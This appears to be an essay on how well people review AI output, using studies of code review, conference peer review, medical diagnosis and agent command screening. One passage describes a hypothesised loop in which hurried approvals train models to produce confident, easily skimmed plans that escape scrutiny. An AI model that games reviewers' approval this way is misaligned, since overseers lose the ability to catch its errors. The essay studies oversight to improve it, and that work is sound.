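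Comparisons can also mislead when they mix different projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review of any kind, and that people took part in reviewing only 15.9%. But within projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, people took part in reviewing nearly the same share of agents' pull requests (30.1%) as of human ones (30.8%).

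About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues count these instructions as human participation. Such an instruction can be part of a good review, since telling the agent what to fix may be quicker than explaining it to a colleague, but it can also come from someone who has read only an error message.

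How often reviewers visibly step in also seems to depend on the AI product. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged changes, 79.1% of which showed no visible feedback or correction by a reviewer. Reviewers visibly gave feedback or made corrections in 29 of 49 changes by GitHub's Copilot but only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. Users of one tool may correct its work before they open a pull request, where researchers can't see it.

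The closest evidence on volume comes from AI research software. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations in early 2024 and from late 2025 to June 2026. In both periods, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

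People reviewed work from high-volume accounts much less often. Forty-two accounts had at least 300 merged changes in a single quarter, or more than three a day. The review rate for their work dropped below 30%, although it was about 40% among projects that were active throughout. In early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, the rate had been only about 50%. People therefore reviewed prolific accounts less even before coding agents became common, and AI makes such accounts easier to run.

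Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of reduced attention. The rate may have fallen for other changes too because the volume of AI-written code leaves reviewers less time for everybody's work. Some of those changes must also contain AI code that left no trace. Longer changes can lower the rate by themselves, since four comments on 200 lines give half the rate of four comments on 100 lines.

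The GitHub trend is consistent with the company's experience. Many public projects had merged agents' work unread in 2025 and later brought it under their usual review practices, while the company started with people reviewing nearly everything and then more than tripled its volume. Together, the studies suggest that review need not decline just because AI wrote the work, but that it does decline when the work grows much faster than the number of reviewers. The studies recorded only visible signs of checking, and none measured what share of errors reviewers caught.

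### Apache DataFusion's 500 open pull requests

A company can tell its engineers to submit less, but an open-source project accepts proposals from anyone, and a small group of maintainers does much of the reviewing. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project's backlog grew from about 300 open pull requests in the summer to 500 by mid-October. If most of that growth took six weeks, about five more pull requests arrived each day than the maintainers could merge or close.

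The number of people submitting their first change each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and some accounts had submitted more than 500 pull requests across GitHub. Lamb, a maintainer, thinks most of the new changes came from short prompts to coding agents and that the people submitting them had barely read them. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but nobody carefully writes and checks 12 changes to a database engine in three hours.

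Before coding agents, a contributor had to learn how DataFusion worked, write the code in Rust and follow the project's procedures. This effort limited the number of submissions. It also showed that the contributor cared about the project, and maintainers felt they owed such contributors a thorough review. They spent the time partly because a newcomer who learned from the feedback might stay and eventually review other people's work.

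In a minute, a contributor can now ask an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects. The maintainer still has to work out whether the bug is real, whether the change fixes its cause, and whether it fits the rest of the system. Lamb often sees code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or one that nobody has, which passing tests can't reveal. He adds that people make the same mistakes without AI, and that most people involved mean well.

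The maintainers responded with several new rules.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contributors without permission to merge code may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts | They have to decide which of their changes matter most |
| The project declines changes from agents that work without meaningful human oversight | Maintainers spend less time on work that nobody has read |
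| Maintainers close changes sooner when a prolific author ignores comments or answers with unedited agent output | Some changes leave the queue without a full review |
| Automatic tests run on the contributor's own GitHub allowance | On the project's own system, waits that had exceeded seven hours on some days fell to minutes |

The first three rules are meant to make the author's effort match the reviewer's more closely. The last shifts a computing cost to the contributor but doesn't shorten the reviewer's reading.

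Lamb also began to spend more effort on some changes. He reviews changes that others have approved and asks for revisions before they go in, partly because he sees maintainers approving work apparently on the word of a coding agent. In one case, the author submitted more than 1,200 lines of tests and code, and the project finally merged a version with 191. Elsewhere, several authors sent patches for separate problems with the same part of the system, and each patch introduced new bugs. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and started a proper redesign. A reviewer who judged each patch alone might well have approved them all.

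The company let more work through with less human review, while DataFusion tried to limit the work and review the important changes properly. An open-source project has good reason to prefer DataFusion's approach, since its maintainers may have to look after the code long after the contributor has gone.

Despite the rules, the number of open pull requests was still climbing in December, and Lamb does not expect that to change. A limit of three per person does little when the number of contributors keeps growing, because 200 newcomers can still have 600 pull requests open. Closing pull requests faster may also mean rejecting some sound changes. For example, a careful beginner who uses AI to improve their English may write replies that look like unedited agent output. Lamb gives no figures for how often sound work is wrongly rejected or how many errors the stricter reviews caught.

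### Nearly 29,000 papers for one conference

Academic conferences have a similar queue, with a fixed deadline. Researchers submit papers, other researchers review them, usually without pay, and organisers accept the best. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Other accounts give totals from about 23,000 to more than 30,000, apparently because they count papers at different stages or leave out some parts of the conference.

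Nobody has shown how much of the increase came from AI, and interest in the field was growing anyway. But the organisers compared papers that shared an author and found what were probably thousands of dual submissions, in which authors send the same or a similar paper to be considered twice. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) suggests that AI has probably contributed to these, because it can produce an alternative version of a paper within seconds. Each version would take up several reviewers' time if nobody noticed the match.

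AAAI mainly dealt with the load by finding more reviewers. Its committee nearly tripled to more than 28,000 people, so the number of papers per member fell by about a third. The organisers also assigned human reviews in stages. Every paper that entered review got at least two, and those that passed the first phase got at least one more. Program chairs Jenkins and Taylor conclude in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (2026) that the process worked.

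Adding reviewers got the papers reviewed, but it is harder to tell whether the reviews were as good as before. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that growth forces conferences to recruit from a wider and potentially less experienced pool. Adding people also creates work. Jenkins and Taylor had not expected the volume of email from about 70,000 authors, who asked some of the same questions thousands of times.

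The load can be heavy even with a large committee. At ICLR, another major AI conference, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews of 19,525 submissions in 2026, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026). That is about four reviews per person and four per paper.

AAAI also tried adding automated reviews to the human ones. An AI system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers, in less than a day and for under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation. Of the people who answered a voluntary survey, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated them better than human reviews at finding technical errors, but more likely to dwell on minor issues.

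Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper. Almost half agreed that it had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and almost half agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Biswas and colleagues reasonably infer that human and AI reviews complement each other. But if people still do all of their own reviews, each AI review is one more document to read, and some respondents found the AI reviews too long.

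Letting AI make the decisions would save more time, but it could leave a conference accepting most of the papers it receives. Verma describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference that had accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two accepted about two thirds. The models had no target acceptance rate and worked from the conference's ordinary instructions, so a better-designed system or a newer model might be much stricter.

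AAAI has limited each author to ten submissions for its 2027 conference. Like DataFusion's limit of three open pull requests, this restrains the most prolific people but does little to limit the total. Even if every paper had five authors, 75,000 people could submit 150,000 papers without breaking the rule.

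## How the four conditions add up

Many reviewers work under several of these conditions at once. A caseworker with a long queue may have three minutes per claim, see only the system's summary and doubt that a manager would support an objection. The losses multiply, because a reviewer can stop a flaw only if it is visible to them and they have the time to find it and the power to act on it.

### An illustrative model

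The model below uses invented numbers and does not describe a real workplace. Let *v* be the share of faults visible in what the reviewer sees, *a* the share of detected faults that the reviewer can stop, and *t* the minutes available for each item. Then

catch rate = *a* × *v* × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/*τ*)),

where *τ* measures how slowly faults come to light. The last factor assumes that a visible fault is equally likely to turn up in each further minute of searching, as long as the reviewer hasn't found it yet. With *τ* at five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of the visible faults in five minutes and 86% in ten.

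Suppose the reviewer has 360 minutes a day and 5% of the items are flawed.

| The reviewer's day | Minutes per item | Catch rate | Flawed items | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items, *v* = 0.8, *a* = 0.9 | 12 | 65% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 120 items, *v* = 0.8, *a* = 0.9 | 3 | 32% | 6 | 4.1 |
| 120 items, *v* = 0.4, *a* = 0.5 | 3 | 9% | 6 | 5.5 |

The reviewer stops about two flaws a day in the second row, up from about one in the first, but almost eight times as many escape. A manager who counted corrections would think the reviewer had become more productive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, warns of the same illusion, in which organisations respond to the errors they detect while the number of undetected errors grows with volume.

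The next table starts from the worst of these days and relieves one condition at a time.

| Change | Catch rate | Flaws that escape (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 5.5 |
| Four times as many reviewers, so 12 minutes per item | 18% | 4.9 |
| Better visibility (*v* = 0.8) | 18% | 4.9 |
| Clearer authority (*a* = 0.9) | 16% | 5.0 |
| All three | 65% | 2.1 |

Quadrupling the staff catches about one more flaw every two days. Even unlimited time could not raise the catch rate above 20%, because the reviewers would still see only 40% of the flaws and be able to stop only half of those. Better visibility adds nine percentage points to the catch rate here, but it would add 33 for reviewers who already had 12 minutes per item and clear authority. An organisation that tries a single remedy and sees little improvement may therefore abandon one that would have worked under better conditions.

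The formula treats the last item of the day like the first, although attention falls over a long session. It also leaves out false alarms and differences in severity. Gaube and colleagues include a step that the formula omits, in which the reviewer interprets what they have noticed. Some of the programmers who missed silent defects failed at this step because they had produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. The formula also treats time, visibility and authority as independent, but in practice they affect one another.

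### How one condition leads to another

The simplest link is that high volume creates time pressure. If 120 items each need 12 minutes and the reviewer has 360 minutes, the reviewer has time for a quarter of the work. Patent offices offer some evidence of how time pressure affects review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on promotions that reduce the hours an examiner gets for each application. After such a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Inexperience is unlikely to explain this, since the examiners had just been promoted.

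Reviewers who search less also see fewer faults. Suppose an AI system's summary reveals 40% of the faults, and opening the full record reveals 80% but takes two minutes. With *a* at 0.9, the catch rates are as follows.

| Minutes per item | Summary only | Record opened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33% | 62% |
| 3 | 16% | 13% |

With three minutes per item, the reviewer catches more without opening the record. The break-even point is about 3.4 minutes per item, or 105 items a day. Above that volume, reviewers have a good reason not to open the record, even if the organisation makes all of it available.

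Weak authority also discourages people from searching. Suppose each escaped flaw costs *H* minutes of work to put right, and *p* is the share of items that are flawed. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute of repairs, so the best time to spend on an item is

*t* = *τ* × ln(*p* × *a* × *v* × *H* / *τ*),

or zero if the result is negative. With 5% of items flawed, *v* at 0.8 and a repair cost of 600 minutes, a reviewer who can stop 90% of the faults they detect should spend 7.3 minutes per item. At 50% the figure drops to 4.4 minutes. A reviewer who can stop only 20% shouldn't start, because the search costs more than it saves.

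This argument is based on incentives, and real reviewers don't calculate this way. But Gaube and colleagues also expect that how burdensome intervening seems will influence how people interpret signs of a problem. A caseworker who knows that objections lead nowhere may start to assume that a doubtful figure is probably fine. A manager who sees the caseworker approving everything might then blame carelessness and order more training, which wouldn't address the cause.

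### When one remedy worsens another condition

Longer explanations can improve visibility, but they take time to read. Like the record in the example above, an explanation that takes two minutes to read helps an unhurried reviewer and harms a hurried one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when the operator had a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

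Hiring more reviewers gives each of them more time, but it can blur responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the work to the other. In the model, adding a second reviewer halves the load from 120 items to 60 and raises the catch rate from 32% to 50%. If confusion over who should act also lowers *a* from 0.9 to 0.6, the catch rate rises only to 34%.

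Giving reviewers the power to halt a system can also create a backlog. At 120 items in a six-hour day, an hour's halt leaves 20 items waiting, and whoever restarts the system has less time for each. Stopping a repeated error may be well worth the delay, but a manager under pressure to clear the queue will notice the delay first.

Organisations sometimes make reviewers keep a written record to show they have paid attention. Keeping the record takes time away from checking, and Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

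### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Skill changes more slowly than any of these conditions. In the model, a less skilled reviewer has a larger *τ*. If *τ* rises from five minutes to eight, the catch rate falls from 65% to 56% on the day with 30 items, and from 32% to 23% on the day with 120. The hurried reviewer loses a larger share of their catches because they have no spare time to make up for working more slowly.

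Bainbridge argued that automation causes this kind of skill loss. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft in which automatic controls did the routine work while a person watched and took over if something went wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time they have to take over. They usually have to do so when the process is already behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

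Knowledge fades as well, because people recall most easily what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations of operators would never have had the chance to learn them.

Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge argued that if a company installed a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, asking a person to check its decisions is "an impossible task". Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

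In a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch argues that these problems remain unresolved. He cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one.

The comparison with AI review is imperfect. Plant operators might not touch the controls for weeks, but a programmer who reviews pull requests reads code all day and keeps practicing that skill. Reviewers are probably most at risk of losing skills that review doesn't exercise, such as designing a program from nothing. They may need those skills to notice that a tidy solution addresses the wrong problem.

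Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe how the damage could spread to the AI system. A tired reviewer approves a plan quickly because it reads well. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next model, which learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then check even less, and their approvals become worse training data.

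This loop can arise unintentionally, but only if a developer trains on approvals without comparing them with an independent measure of quality. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem, not one they have observed.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they reply, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn how they behave. The second reply seems stronger, since a reviewer who has learned where one model tends to fail may have to start again with the next.

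### Do people lose skills when they work with AI?

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, with an average of almost 28 years' experience. After the centres introduced the software, it was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

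The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. It matters for review because a doctor who finds fewer growths without the software is also less likely to notice one that the software has missed.

There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The doctors may have been more rushed or tired, in which case volume caused the drop. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

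The study's other measures don't clearly show a loss either. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped test the workload explanation. Sánchez classes the result as a signal that needs confirmation, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

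A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI period |
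|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they did not clearly keep the gain. Some of them performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change. For the experienced doctors, the results make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one.

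Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without AI again. If so, it would look more like a habit of relying on the software than a fading skill. But a reviewer who uses AI every day would never get the break needed to recover.

Short experiments show a related effect in people who are learning or practising. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some of them use an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. The gap appeared after a session of about 15 minutes.

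People who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. They chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also found that later performance depended more on how much independent reasoning people kept doing than on how often they asked for help.

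These participants were members of the public whose pay did not depend on their answers. They had missed some practice rather than lost a skill built up over decades. The result is therefore more relevant to junior staff who review AI work before they have learned to do it themselves, the later generation Bainbridge worried about.

Evidence that people lose skill at checking itself is weaker. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three surveys and interpreted their falling confidence in verifying AI answers as a loss of competence. But confidence is a poor measure of how well people check, and some may have become more realistic about their ability. For software engineering, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds only industry data and self-reports, and no causal evidence yet. Skill loss among reviewers is plausible, but nobody has shown how large it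 is or how long it lasts.

### When light review makes sense

Checking everything thoroughly would be a mistake even with skilled reviewers, because their time has other uses. Factory engineers have long taken this into account when planning inspections. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) calculates a working speed that balances the cost of the inspector's time against the cost of errors.

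According to the formula for the best checking time, if 5% of items are flawed, *v* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.9, checking is worthwhile only when an escaped flaw takes more than about 139 minutes to fix. If only 1% of items are flawed, the threshold rises to almost 12 hours. A team that uses AI to draft internal meeting notes could reasonably skim the notes and correct mistakes when somebody notices them.

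Light review of minor items also leaves more time for serious ones. Suppose 30 of the day's 120 items could do serious harm. A reviewer who spends nine minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the other 90 will catch 60% of the serious flaws, compared with 32% if they divide the time equally. They will catch fewer flaws in total, about 1.5 a day instead of 1.9, but this is worthwhile if the organisation has identified the right 30 items.

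In the large Swedish breast screening trial, AI support helped radiologists find more cancers and cut the work of reading scans by 44% compared with having two radiologists read each one. Sánchez reports that cancers found between screening rounds were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, but it shows that less human reading need not mean more missed cancers, at least with a well-tested system and a narrow task.

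The calculation goes wrong when people misjudge the risk. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed drafted briefs. When it relied too much on the drafter, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. Each wrong figure led to a loss of 600 minutes, or an average of 135 minutes per brief. If that loss had been less than about 95 minutes per wrong figure, the reduced checking would have saved time overall.

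Rare disasters are easy to leave out of such estimates. If 99 flaws in 100 take an hour to fix and the other takes 1,000 hours, the average is about 11 hours. A team that has seen only the small flaws will assume each takes an hour and decide that review isn't worthwhile. By the formula, it should spend almost eight minutes on each item if 5% of items are flawed.

Before an organisation stops reviewing a type of work, it also needs evidence that errors are rare enough. *Counting the Bandages* proposes dividing three by the highest acceptable error rate and auditing that many items without finding an error. If the true rate were at that limit, the chance of finding no errors would be only about 5%. If an error takes 600 minutes to repair, the limit in the model is about 1.2%, which requires roughly 260 clean audits. This assumes that the auditors find every error. If they catch only 65%, like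 the reviewer with 12 minutes per item, they need about 400.

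## Measures that have been tested

Organisations often start by training or warning reviewers, because this costs little and leaves the rest of the work unchanged. They can also change which items reach reviewers, how managers treat review, or how the AI system behaves while it works.

### Training and general warnings

Training alone seems to be weak protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

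| | Original recommendations (22 physicians) | Errors planted in three of six cases (22 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for the leading diagnosis. These averages understate the harm from flawed advice because they include the three cases in which the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group scored only about 62% on the cases with flawed advice, on either measure. The averages also include participants who didn't consult the AI and so could not have been misled by it. Consulting it was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so.

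In the trial, a large problem remained after physicians had taken a 20-hour training course. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

A warning costs less than a course, and there is better evidence that it changes what people do. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong about one type, in which the two colours were fairly close in number but a careful person could still see the right answer. Participants later carried on without the AI.

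The table shows how often participants got the misleading type wrong. The first three rows come from an experiment with 175 students, and the last two from one with 198 people recruited online.

| What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
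| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| AI can help, but can also be biased and wrong | 17% | 14% |
| AI can help | 30% | 28% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error is better than stressing accuracy. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for having a warning at all, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant.

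The students who read nothing about accuracy guessed the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups, but they followed its bad advice most often. So people can know roughly how often a system fails and still not check it, and the warning may have worked mainly by prompting the students who read it to check.

In a third experiment, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI. The second experiment took participants about 14 minutes, so it provides little evidence about how well a warning works after a caseworker has seen it every morning for a year. The research on phone permissions suggests that people would stop reading it.

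Paying people for accuracy may help a little. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. When participants were paid for accuracy, they asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still withheld answers far less often than people without AI. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants and found no meaningful effect, perhaps because most people did not expect to win it.

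### Warnings about particular cases

A general warning doesn't show reviewers where to look for errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested more specific cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations, and planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations, and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

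Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be trivial or large. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it could direct physicians' attention to the flawed cases.

A traffic light can also make review worse, because reviewers may relax when they see green. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors with no light, 60% when the light is red and 20% when it is green. If the light turns red for a share *s* of the errors, then

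catch rate = 0.6*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*).

A light that detects 80% of errors raises the catch rate to 52%, but one that detects 40% lowers it to 36%, which is worse than having no light. In this example, the light has to detect more than half of the errors to raise the catch rate. A hospital would need to measure the light's detection rate on its own cases, since several models can miss the same errors and agree on a wrong answer.

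### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Anchoring depends on seeing the suggestion first, so one remedy is to make people record their own view before the AI's appears. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading AI advice treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

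Half of the recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and half contained a plausible mistake. An answer counted as correct only if both its plan and its reason matched the panel's.

| | Judged first, then saw the AI | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the advice was sound | 65.2% | 66.2% |

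When the AI's advice was misleading, people who made their own judgment first did about as well as a third group that had no AI. This is consistent with Swaroop and colleagues' finding that people under time pressure accepted more wrong advice when they saw the advice before answering.

The cost under sound advice is less certain than the one-point difference in the table suggests. The gap was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval allows for a loss of roughly 12 points. This matters because most AI advice in a real workplace is sound. If judging first gains 16 points when the AI is wrong and loses *L* points when it is right, it pays off only when the share of wrong advice exceeds

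*L* / (16 + *L*).

The threshold is an AI error rate of about 6% if the loss is one point and about 43% if it is 12 points. Few organisations would keep using a system that was wrong 43% of the time. The calculation counts every mistake equally, so a hospital that cares most about the AI's dangerous errors might accept the trade at a much lower error rate.

A trial with doctors suggests that reviewers may perform worse if they answer before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The three-point gap between the groups could be due to chance, but physicians who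 saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The AI in this trial was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so following it was a good strategy. The trial therefore mostly measured the drawbacks of judging first and could hardly detect whether it keeps people from accepting the AI's mistakes.

The study also revealed a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. When physicians went first, they pasted their own answers into the system before it analysed the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had apparently anchored on the physician's answers. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should have the AI analyse the case before giving it the physician's view.

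Judging first also takes a lot of time when the AI's output is long. A doctor who writes a full reply before opening the AI's draft saves no time. The doctor could instead note two or three things the reply must contain, which might also help catch omissions, but none of these trials tested this approach.

### Showing the AI's answer only when it disagrees

A less demanding design lets people work alone and interrupts them only when the AI's answer differs from theirs. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this design with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI classified 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

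| Errors, as a share of all decisions | AI's answer always visible | AI's answer shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's correct answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so never saw its answer | – | 1.9% |
| Total | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Participants did better with either design than without AI, and the difference between the two designs' totals was not significant. But based on these figures, participants caught about 72% of the AI's errors when its answer was always visible and 62% when it appeared only on disagreement.

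Some of those losses came from people giving up a correct answer once they saw that the AI disagreed. Their first answers were right for 74% of the pairs that the AI got wrong. On pairs that the AI got right, the same prompt raised accuracy from 89% to about 96%. An organisation that looked only at total errors would prefer this design, even though it made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

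Letting people decide when to see the AI's answer did not improve results either. In another of the experiments, 80 participants could request the answer and did so for about 27% of pairs. They asked when they were unsure, which is also when they were most likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Sorting work by risk

None of these measures gives a reviewer more time. Sorting can, if it moves minutes from safe items to dangerous ones. In the earlier example of a reviewer with 120 items a day, nine minutes on each of the 30 riskiest items and one minute on each of the rest raised the catch rate for serious flaws from 32% to 60%. That assumed perfect sorting. If the 30 items contain only a share *s* of the serious flaws, then

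catch rate = 0.60*s* + 0.13(1 − *s*).

Sorting items by risk works better than giving each item equal time when *s* is above about 40%. Picking 30 items at random would give an *s* of 25%, so even a mediocre way of ranking risk can be worth using. A bad ranking does harm, because the flaws it misplaces get a third of the attention they would get with equal time.

People seem to prefer checking a selection of the AI's work to checking all of it. Participants in grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Some also liked choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, but this doesn't sort the tests by risk.

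AI may be making some familiar signs of risk less useful. Programmers used to review a change less rigorously if its author usually wrote working code. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) said that every change now needed the scrutiny they would give an intern's work, because a trusted colleague may not have read the code an AI agent wrote. Which parts of the system a change affects and whether it can be reversed should be more dependable signs of risk than who submitted it.

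Asking people to approve plans instead of individual steps is another way to focus their attention on important decisions. One decision about a plan can replace 40 about commands, and it comes before the agent has done any work. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of plans, so they clearly engage with them. But an agent can carry out a good plan badly, so it would still need to return for approval when it departs from the plan or reaches a step that nobody can undo. Researchers would have to plant flaws in both plans and later steps to find out whether plan approval catches more errors than step-by-step approval.

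### What people miss behind an automated screen

Automated screening takes selection further, because people see only the items that software flags. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A screen that flags 90% of dangerous commands and 0.5% of harmless ones would send the reviewer about 14 commands a day, nine of them dangerous.

Reviewing only the commands that an automated screen flags is a much better job for a person. The reviewer has time to examine each command and, because dangerous ones are no longer rare, good reason to keep looking. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment with paid testers, so a screen this effective is realistic for obvious dangers.

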